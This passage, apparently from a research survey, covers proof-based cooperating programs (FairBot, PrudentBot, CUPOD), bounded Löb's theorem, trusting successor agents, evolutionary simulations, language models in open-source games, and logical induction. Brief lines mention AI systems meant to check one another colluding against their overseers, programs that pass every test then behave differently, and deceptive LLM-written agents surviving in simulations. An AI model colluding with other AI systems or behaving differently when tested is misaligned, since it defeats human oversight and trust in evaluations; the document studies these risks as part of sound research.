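- **D, C** against CooperateBot, DBot, CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except FairBot(k).
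- **D, D** against DefectBot and DIMCID, and against two programs that run their opponent in other matches first. TitForTatBot copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

If certificates fit within the limit on proof length, PrudentBot gets the results that Barasz and colleagues proved for the unbounded version against FairBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and itself. Otherwise, it defects against all fourteen programs, including its own copy. It is therefore unsettled whether those results still hold under such a limit for a PrudentBot that uses one system and one budget.

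A designer could let a bounded program use a stronger system than S. Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system, only a larger budget, which is true of their library because every program there uses S. As Pudlák points out, a system that proves the consistency of S can prove Con(k) in about lg k characters, by applying the general result to k. Suppose PrudentBot(k) runs its DefectBot test in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The certificate for FairBot(k) then fits easily within the budget when k is large. The two programs otherwise need to prove only that some proof exists, so they should cooperate, as they do without limits.

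### Trusting proofs up to a fixed length

Failure certificates also let a system S trust its own proofs up to any fixed length. For each fixed n, S proves □ₙp → p, "if p has a proof of at most n characters, then p", for every sentence p. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because S may need a different proof for each n. A single proof that covered every n would also prove □p → p, which S can prove only if it proves p.

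If p is a theorem of S, a proof of p also proves □ₙp → p, and it need not get much longer as n grows. If p is not a theorem, the length of the shortest proof of □ₙp → p must grow at least as fast as some power of n. This is because adding the negation of p to S gives a consistent system in which a proof of □ₙp → p yields a proof that p has no proof of at most n characters in S. That is in effect a statement of bounded consistency for the enlarged system, so Friedman's lower bound applies. When p is "0 = 1", □ₙp → p is Con(n).

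The cost can also stay below some polynomial in n. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, proved this for a system much weaker than Peano Arithmetic, in which induction applies only to formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. They measure a proof by its code number instead of its length, but the number of digits in the code plays the same role as n. Their proof again defines truth for short sentences:

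1. S defines truth for sentences of at most n characters. The definition itself has a length proportional to n.
2. S proves that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, at a cost of the order of n² characters for each kind of axiom or rule.
3. S concludes that the last line of any proof of at most n characters is true.
4. If that line is p, S goes from "p is true" to p itself, which its definition of truth allows for each particular short sentence.

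The weak system cannot assume that its induction axioms are true, and much of the work goes into giving a short proof that they are. Verbrugge and Visser also list Peano Arithmetic among the systems for which the principle holds.

The theorem also shows that the system can prove that, for every n, there is a proof of □ₙp → p. A single proof of fixed length establishes this, although the proofs it describes get longer as n grows. The system still cannot conclude that □ₙp → p is true for every n, because this would require assuming that whatever those proofs conclude is true.

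This suggests another way to repair the bounded PrudentBot without a stronger system, by giving its DefectBot test a larger budget than k, such as a suitable power of k. The certificate that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot then fits within the test's budget. It is too long for FairBot(k) to write out, but FairBot(k) only has to prove that it exists, and S has a short proof of that. PrudentBot and FairBot(k) should therefore cooperate for large k.

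### A successor with a smaller budget

The Löbian obstacle arises when agent A tries to prove that whatever its successor B proves safe is safe. Suppose instead that B acts only on proofs of at most n characters. A can then reason inside S:

1. If B does a, then □ₙSafe(a). B's source code shows this.
2. □ₙSafe(a) → Safe(a). S proves this for each fixed n.
3. If B does a, then Safe(a).

A does not need to know which action B will choose, or to prove in advance that every action open to B is safe. Verbrugge and Visser note that their theorem also covers formulas with a variable, so a single proof of line 2 can cover all the actions. Payor was therefore right that a long enough proof can justify trust in such a successor, and its length is at most polynomial in n.

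Even if the proof length needed to trust a successor grows only polynomially with the successor's budget, budgets shrink quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose that trusting proofs of n characters takes a proof of n² characters. An agent with a budget of 2⁴⁰ characters, or about a trillion, can approve a successor with a budget of 2²⁰, or about a million. That successor can approve one with a budget of about a thousand, which can approve one with a budget of 32, and almost no useful proof is that short. Every generation keeps the same axioms but is limited to shorter proofs, whereas in the descending chain of theories S₇, S₆ and so on, each generation gives up an axiom about soundness.

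Giving each agent a small budget for ordinary actions and a large one for approving successors does not solve the problem in general. Building a successor is also an action, so agent A has to trust the long proofs that its successor B will use to approve the next agent.

The number of generations depends heavily on exactly how many characters an agent needs to trust proofs of a given length. If trusting proofs of n characters took only n + (lg n)² characters, a line starting with a budget of 2⁴⁰ characters would lose about 1,600 per generation and could continue for hundreds of millions of generations.

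To approve a successor with the same budget k in this way, A would have to prove line 2 for n = k within k characters. Suppose S can quickly prove that some possible action is unsafe. For that action, line 2 implies that "the action is safe" has no proof of at most k characters, and therefore that no contradiction has a proof slightly shorter than that. A would then have proved bounded consistency up to about k within its budget of k. If agents could do this for all large k, they would settle the question behind the hinges.

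Approving a successor with stronger axioms may require far longer proofs, even if the successor's budget is small. Suppose A uses PA and B uses PA+1 with a budget of n. If PA+1 had a contradiction of fewer than n characters, B could prove that any action was safe, so A must at least rule out such contradictions. Pudlák conjectured that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the proofs A would need. The conjecture was still open when Freund and Pakhomov discussed it in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). They note that proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

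*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what this would mean for a person. Ulphia, an imaginary sceptic, doesn't consider "PA is consistent" meaningful, but she does accept claims such as "the shortest proof of a contradiction in PA has more than n characters". If she trusts only a weaker system and conjectures of this kind are true, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. She may still think it worthwhile to search for a longer contradiction. An agent that uses PA would have the same difficulty with a successor that uses PA+1.

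Some axioms that a system cannot prove are easier for it to certify as safe to add. The system can prove, in a number of characters polynomial in n, that adding such an axiom produces no contradiction of at most n characters. Pavel Hrubeš constructed artificial examples. Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural one for PA, its "slow consistency", which is a weaker form of the claim that PA is consistent.

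## Which bounded programs cooperate, and which survive

Critch and colleagues use FairBot(k), CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) as simple models of institutions. A company can read another company's bylaws before deciding whether to work with it, much as FairBot reads its opponent's code. To work out which program a player should submit, we first need to know how individual matches end, which is hard to predict by intuition.

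### Generous rules that lead to defection

CUPOD(k) defects only if it proves that its opponent defects, so if S is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. FairBot(k) defects by default, so many readers expect two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two FairBots.

For large k, two CUPODs defect. Let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". The source code implies □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, S has a short proof of p(k). Both copies find it and defect. The same argument, with cooperation in place of defection, shows that two FairBots cooperate.

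Critch and colleagues argue that two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If the institutions then open their records to each other, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling, so Critch and colleagues recommend that they adopt rules like FairBot's first. A program also benefits from being easy to read when it plays FairBot, because FairBot defects if the program's code is too tangled to analyse within FairBot's budget, even if the program cooperates.

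CIMCIC(k) needs to prove only that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, but it is also unexploitable. Whenever it cooperates, both the proved sentence and its "if" clause are true, so the opponent also cooperates. CIMCIC cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the sentence it must prove has the form "if p, then p", which is trivial to prove. If two CIMCIC programs have different code, the bounded theorem applies to the sentence "both programs cooperate", because a short proof of that sentence gives each program the conditional it searches for. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate for large k.

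The results also hold with some randomness. Critch and colleagues define a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 80% and 81%.

Economists have long studied self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a currency crisis in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. Their models usually involve repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without explaining how the players come to know each other's strategies. In the matches above, each program reads the other's code once and the prediction comes true, without repeated interaction or an assumed equilibrium. The analogy with real institutions is looser, because the theorems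 require reasoners that can represent their own derivations and the resources needed to produce them. The paper also quotes Paul Krugman's doubts that the currency crises of the 1990s were self-fulfilling.

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, several of which concern searches that fail. One adds a third move, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A sensible program would look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then of mutual defection, and encroach only if it found neither. Designing it is hard because the second search depends on the first one failing. Another problem is to find a provability logic that tracks proof lengths, which designers could use to work out how large a budget each match needs. A third problem is to determine what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD.

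### FairBot against CUPOD

If S is sound, only three results are possible when FairBot(k) plays CUPOD(k):

- FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and both cooperate.
- CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot defects, and both defect.
- Neither finds a proof, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The searches cannot both succeed, because FairBot would then cooperate although S had proved that it defects.

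Critch and colleagues conjectured that neither program finds a proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, which suggests that the two searches succeed or fail together. But as they point out, the swap doesn't exchange the two moves inside the proof checker. If S codes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, for example, a proof about cooperation may have no counterpart about defection of the same length.

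Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for a system in which nothing distinguishes the two moves. Their S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C for "cooperate" and c_D for "defect", and this axiom:

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

A second axiom is the same statement with c_C and c_D exchanged. The constants therefore stand for 0 and 1, but S doesn't determine which is which. The proof has four steps:

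1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D on every line. The rules of logic don't depend on which constants appear, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither constant, and each of the two new axioms turns into the other. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence, with the same length.
2. FairBot searches for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". Exchanging the moves and the programs gives "FairBot(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is the sentence CUPOD searches for.
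3. By step 1, either both sentences have a proof of at most k characters or neither does.
4. Both searches cannot succeed, so both fail. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

In step 2, a sentence about a program must name it in a way that changes when c_C and c_D are exchanged. The obvious name, the program's code number, would stay the same, so the new sentence would still be about the old program. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program by a number that it shares with its mirror image, followed by the two constants in one order or the other. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of FairBot(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

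CUPOD cooperates, but FairBot cannot prove this within its budget, so FairBot defects. The result holds for every k, because the argument compares two proof lengths without estimating either.

The argument depends on exact symmetry. Both programs must have the same budget, and every symbol must count equally towards a proof's length. If "cooperate" took more characters to write than "defect", a proof that just fitted within k might not fit after the two words were exchanged. The second axiom is also included to preserve symmetry, because deriving it from the first in S would add a few lines to the proof. Many ordinary proof systems lack these features, and for them the argument doesn't rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

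Lean has checked the proofs of this theorem and the rest of the framework, so a reader needs to examine only ten definitions to understand what the theorems mean, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays.

### Eight programs against one another

Duclaux and colleagues then used the results of single matches to ask which programs players should submit. Their main experiment uses eight programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and FairBot and CUPOD search for proofs. The other four, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot, first run their opponent in other matches, such as those against CooperateBot or DefectBot.

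The table gives the results for all large k, listing the left-hand program's move first. The entries marked † assume that no failure certificate fits within the budget. If certificates did fit, both matches would end in mutual cooperation.

| | FairBot | CUPOD | CooperateBot | DefectBot | EBot | OBot | DBot | TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D | D, C† | D, D | D, C† | C, C |
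| **CUPOD** | C, D | D, D | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **EBot** | C, D† | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| **OBot** | D, D | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, C | D, C |
| **DBot** | C, D† | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, D | C, D | D, D | C, D |
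| **TitForTatBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, C |

No program in the table exploits DefectBot, OBot or FairBot. Of these three, only FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

### Equilibria among the eight programs

Each player now chooses one of the eight programs, possibly at random. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. If only one program defects, it earns 3 and the other gets −1. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 *extreme equilibria*, the corner points from which one can build all the other equilibria by mixing. They fall into three separate components:

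| Component | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. In the equilibria with full defection, players choose DefectBot, either alone or mixed with OBot.

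In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. The figure follows from the table. These equilibria use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot. Suppose a player chooses them with probabilities c, t and f. The other player earns 2 with any of the three, so no other program may earn more than 2:

1. DefectBot would earn 3c, because only CooperateBot cooperates with it. So c is at most 2/3.
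2. OBot would earn 2c + 3t, because it cooperates with CooperateBot and exploits TitForTatBot. So 2c + 3t is at most 2.
3. Together these limits allow c + t to be at most 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for FairBot.

The minimum occurs when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can make up most of a cooperative mixture, but without some FairBots, an agent would do better by switching to DefectBot or OBot.

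### Which programs survive

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so it matters which equilibrium players are likely to reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with random shares of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew whenever it earned more than the population average (biologists call this rule *replicator dynamics*).

If no failure certificate fits within the budget, all 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. FairBot survives in every one, with a final share between about 15% and 100%. It survives alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs, alongside only TitForTatBot in 30, and alongside only CooperateBot in 7. In the other 8, it is the only survivor.

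If certificates do fit, 959 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends. Two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but no population settles at either. Cooperation is slightly less likely to spread when more proofs succeed, because FairBot can now prove that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. It therefore cooperates in return and earns 2 from each instead of 3, while they earn 2 instead of −1. FairBot still invades a population of defectors, but very slowly.

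Cooperation also depends on which programs are included. The remaining comparisons assume that no certificate fits. All the populations still reach full cooperation when CUPOD is removed, but only 97.5% do when CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot are added. DupocTrollBot singles out FairBot(k), which scores 0 against it, while DefectBot scores 3. When the library also includes CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population reaches full cooperation again, and CIMCIC survives alongside FairBot each time. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it.

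One open problem from 2022 is to determine when a population that contains FairBots will evolve until every program rewards provable cooperation. These simulations don't reach that point, even when every program cooperates. TitForTatBot survived in 985 of the 1,000 original runs, and it defects against EBot even though EBot's cooperation is easy to prove.

The simulations also let FairBot search for proofs without a penalty. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot gets the same payoff as FairBot without searching. If searching reduced FairBot's payoff even slightly, its share of the population would fall until DefectBot or OBot could profit. Critch and colleagues had suggested penalizing PrudentBot for its additional search in this kind of study, and the same penalty would matter for FairBot.

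### Knowing only part of the opponent's program

So far each program has read its opponent's full source code. Real institutions know less about each other, but Critch and colleagues argue that they often know enough. To reach a Nash equilibrium in a game played once, players must already have some way to learn what the others will do. They could often use the same method to reveal binding rules, and so reach a better outcome than the Nash equilibrium.

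Duclaux and colleagues make precise what such a channel has to reveal. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, in the form of probabilities over the possible programs. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which they choose programs without randomising have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

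1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and make moves a and b.
2. The first player could switch to a program that looks the same but plays the best reply to b. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play b.
3. In equilibrium this switch cannot pay, so a is already a best reply to b. The same argument shows that b is a best reply to a.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Testing a program on a known set of inputs, for example, doesn't help if the program can pass every test and then behave differently in the match. The same applies to an institution that publishes its rules but can ignore them unseen. Conversely, programs that always play the moves of a Nash equilibrium are in equilibrium whatever the players can observe.

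Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with the same eight programs, giving each one partial information about its opponent. Each program applies its usual rule to every opponent it considers possible, and cooperates if the opponents for which the rule returns "cooperate" have a total probability of at least α, the *caution* level. FairBot is no longer safe from exploitation, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved will cooperate.

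Each belief gives more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. A *behavioural* signal measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and a *syntactic* signal compares the structure of their source code. The transparency level t is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so t = 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

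At each caution level there is a lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 leads to mutual defection. One step higher, at t = 0.48, full cooperation is possible in equilibrium, and all the simulated populations end in full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of t with behavioural signals. In those ranges, they cycle among CUPOD, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both programs cooperate in about a fifth of the matches on average.

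Some of this sharpness comes from the design. A program's move changes only when a probability crosses α, so a small increase in transparency usually changes nothing and occasionally changes a whole match. The thresholds also assume that no failure certificate fits. If certificates fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and then disappear as transparency increases. The general finding that more information supports more cooperation is therefore more reliable than any single threshold.

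Duclaux and colleagues are interested in transparency because AI systems meant to check one another might instead collude against their overseers, and knowing more about each other could make this easier.

### Running the opponent with random stopping

A program can also respond to its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent's program, without proving anything about it. Two programs that always run each other never finish, but in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which avoids this by stopping at random. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

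When two copies play, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run returns "cooperate" and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. DefectBot then earns 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε, on average. This is at most 3 if ε is at most 2/3, so a player gains nothing by switching to DefectBot.

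The note's main result is that this program cooperates with the provers. Let q be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". S can prove each step:

1. If □q, then FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, whether it copies FairBot's move or cooperates outright.
3. So □q → q, and by Löb's theorem, q.

Even Löb's theorem is unnecessary against CIMCIC, because line 2, with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, is already the sentence CIMCIC tries to prove. PrudentBot needs a small change because it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot accept any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot, which cooperates only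 with exact copies of itself, doesn't cooperate with any of these programs.

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but the three steps above also fit the bounded theorem, so the result should hold for FairBot(k) when k is large. The simulator may be slow in practice, because it has to run FairBot(k)'s whole proof search to copy its move. Simulation saves time only when the opponent is quick to run. It has a clearer advantage when the opponent is something like a large neural network, which may be easy to run but nearly impossible to prove theorems about.

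Games with three players are harder for simulators. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number of runs keeps growing. Running one randomly chosen opponent avoids this but can leave a program without enough information to decide whom to punish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give an example in which each player gets 6 if all three cooperate. Player 2 gets 11 if it defects alone, but only 5 if player 3 then defects as well and player 1 punishes player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and the simulation defects, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 was only responding to a defection by player 3.

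Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise, it simulates the earlier rounds by running every program on shortened copies of the sequence, then responds to the whole history. The simulations can't nest deeper than the count, so the programs stop with probability 1.

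With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them down to. Tennenholtz proved nearly the same result for programs that compare source code, but those programs are sensitive to small changes in the text. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program has only its own random numbers, no simulation-based program can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Their design still reaches more equilibria than the 2019 program, including full cooperation in the three-player example.

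### Language models as players and judges

Language models can write and read these programs, though usually without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Agents based on another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round, and later relied mainly on the history of play. In simulated populations based on the payoffs, agents told to avoid deception could survive in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but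 so could deceptive ones. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both kinds.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used nine strategies written as short texts in plain English instead of code. A language model read both players' texts and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money equally or keep it all. The top three strategies all took account of how the other player would behave. The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. It scored 59.1, while always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models, acting as judges, agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, just as cooperation and defection both seem possible at first for two FairBots. Löb's theorem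 shows that two FairBots cooperate, but Mirror's rule doesn't determine what its copies do, and they shared because the first model chose that reading.

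## Belief in place of proof

All the agents so far accept a statement only when they can prove it. Suppose instead that an agent gives every statement a probability, and *believes* x, written Bel(x), when that probability is above some threshold, such as 0.9. The belief version of Löb's theorem would be that if the agent can prove "if I believe x, then x", it can prove x. This version is false, an observation that Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong in 2013.

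### Why Löb's theorem fails

An agent that knows the basic rules of probability can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability near 0, and therefore that it doesn't believe 0 = 1. This lets it prove the sentence "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the "if" clause is false. It shouldn't conclude from this that 0 = 1.

A proof system can't take the first step of this argument because, by Gödel's second theorem, it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, even if it never does. An agent that assigns probabilities can know that it doesn't believe x, so it can think its belief in x would be accurate without believing x. In the same way, a forecaster can trust her forecasts and still give rain a 1% chance.

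When probabilistic belief replaces proof, the usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at internal necessitation, □p → □□p. The counterpart for belief is "if I give x a probability above 0.9, then I am certain that I do". In general, though, the agent can be certain only that the probability is above 0.9 minus some tiny amount, and the proof needs the same threshold on both sides of the implication.

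*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a short argument that the version without slack is inconsistent, even for complete certainty. The argument adds the rule "if I am certain of x, then I am certain that I am certain of x" to a few basic rules of probability. It then uses a sentence λ that is equivalent to "I am not certain of λ".

1. The agent is certain of this equivalence. So if it is certain that it is certain of λ, it is also certain that λ is false.
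2. Suppose it is certain of λ. By the added rule, it is certain that it is certain of λ, and so by line 1 it is certain that λ is false.
3. Nobody can give both λ and its negation a probability of 1. So the agent is not certain of λ.
4. This is equivalent to λ, so the agent has proved λ. It is certain of whatever it proves, which contradicts line 3.

If we replace certainty with provability, the argument fails at line 3, because PA cannot prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

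### Easier self-trust, harder cooperation

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that replacing proof with probabilistic belief has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is that the Löbian obstacle no longer prevents an agent from trusting its successor, in the sense of expecting most of the successor's beliefs to be true. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the proof-based approach to successors because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

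The proof that two FairBots cooperate no longer works when belief replaces proof. Suppose two identical programs each cooperate if and only if they believe that the other will, and let C be the statement "the program cooperates". Then C ↔ Bel(C). If Bel meant provability, Löb's theorem would show that C is true. With belief, C can be either true or false. If the programs give C a probability of 1, they know that they believe C, so they cooperate. If they give it 0, they know that they don't believe C, so they defect. Mutual defection is therefore possible for these programs, although it is impossible for two FairBots.

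### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

The absence of an obstacle doesn't show that an agent can have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a logic for this by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The language of the logic includes a symbol P for the system's own probabilities, and the system satisfies a *reflection principle*:

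If a < P(x) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(x) < b".

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) applies the reflection principle to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". A system that knew its exact probability for this sentence would contradict itself. If the probability were below 30%, the system would be certain that the sentence was true, and if it were 30% or more, certain that it was false. Under the reflection principle, the system assigns the sentence a probability of exactly 30%, but it is certain only that this probability lies within a range, such as between 29.99% and 30.001%. It can narrow the range indefinitely, but never to a single point, and it gives a 30% chance that the probability is very slightly below 30%. One of the logic's developers called this a modest limitation in the comments, because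 programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

A standard fixed-point theorem shows that probabilities of this kind exist, but it gives no way to find them, and no program can compute them. Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a computable version and a worked example of an agent that used that version to modify itself.

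An agent that chooses actions using these probabilities can settle on the worse action because it is certain it will take it. In an example from the comments, G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.1", so the system gives G a probability of 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always yields 5. A therefore looks worth about 9. But if the agent is certain that it will take B, its expectations about A are conditional on something it gives a probability of 0, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain them. The agent can consistently expect that if it took A, G would more likely than not be true. A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as it was certain it would. As with a spurious proof, the mistaken expectation survives because the agent never takes the action that would test it.

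Another commenter sketched an argument that players who share these probabilities and each maximise their expected payoff will play a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

### Prices for sentences nobody has proved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, computable in principle, for handling uncertainty about logical facts, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit will be less sure.

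A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as a theorem prover slowly produces theorems. Each probability serves as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders may buy or sell shares at the day's price, using any strategy that a program can compute in time polynomial in the day number. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theorem prover, a program can compute a logical inductor.

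To show that the prices have some good property, one describes a trader who would profit if they didn't. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle, or a trader could repeatedly buy the sentence low and sell it high. The same kind of argument applies to a sequence of theorems, one for each day, that is easy to write down. If the nth theorem kept selling for well under $1 on day n, a trader could profit by buying each one and waiting for the theorem prover to confirm it. So the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof appears long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

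A logical inductor can assign high probability to facts about proof searches that a bounded prover struggles to certify. For every n, the sentence "no proof of at most n characters shows that DefectBot cooperates" is a theorem. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows, even if no proof of that sentence fits within n characters.

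Consistency works the same way. If PA is consistent, an inductor that gets its theorems from PA comes to expect, by day n, that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) characters, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. It comes to expect the same of stronger consistent theories, such as ZFC. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that are easy to name, often well before anyone could find the contradiction. But its probability for "PA is consistent", with no limit on proof length, never approaches 0 or 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that statement.

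The inductor treats unfinished computations similarly. Given an easily generated sequence of programs that all stop, it learns to expect, by day n, that the nth one will stop, however long that program runs. If the programs never stop but PA can't prove it, the inductor never becomes certain that they don't stop, but it learns to give almost no probability to the nth program stopping within f(n) steps.

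These results all concern the long run and give no useful estimate of how many days it takes to get there. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Trusting one's later beliefs

An abridged version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes what a logical inductor believes about its own beliefs. The inductor learns to predict its current probabilities to any fixed precision. Its probability for a sentence equivalent to "today's probability for this sentence is below 80%" approaches 80%. This is similar to the result in the 2013 logic, but here a program can compute the probability.

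An agent may not trust its later beliefs even if its probability today equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. For example, an agent that gives x a probability of 50% might expect to learn tomorrow whether x is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected probability for tomorrow would still be 50%. Logical inductors satisfy this averaging condition in the limit, but trust requires more.

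A better condition is that if the agent were told "later you will give x a probability above p", it would now give x a probability of at least p. No good reasoner satisfies this literally. Suppose x is equivalent to "my later probability for x is below p". An agent told that its later probability is above p knows that x is false and should give it almost no probability. The condition fails because the agent now has a precise fact about its later probability that its later self lacks.

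The self-trust theorem avoids this by blurring the information. Let w be a weight that is 0 when the later probability is below p, 1 when it is well above p, and rises steadily in between over a narrow range. Let T be 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. Then, for large n, the inductor's expectations on day n satisfy

E(T × w) ≥ p × E(w),

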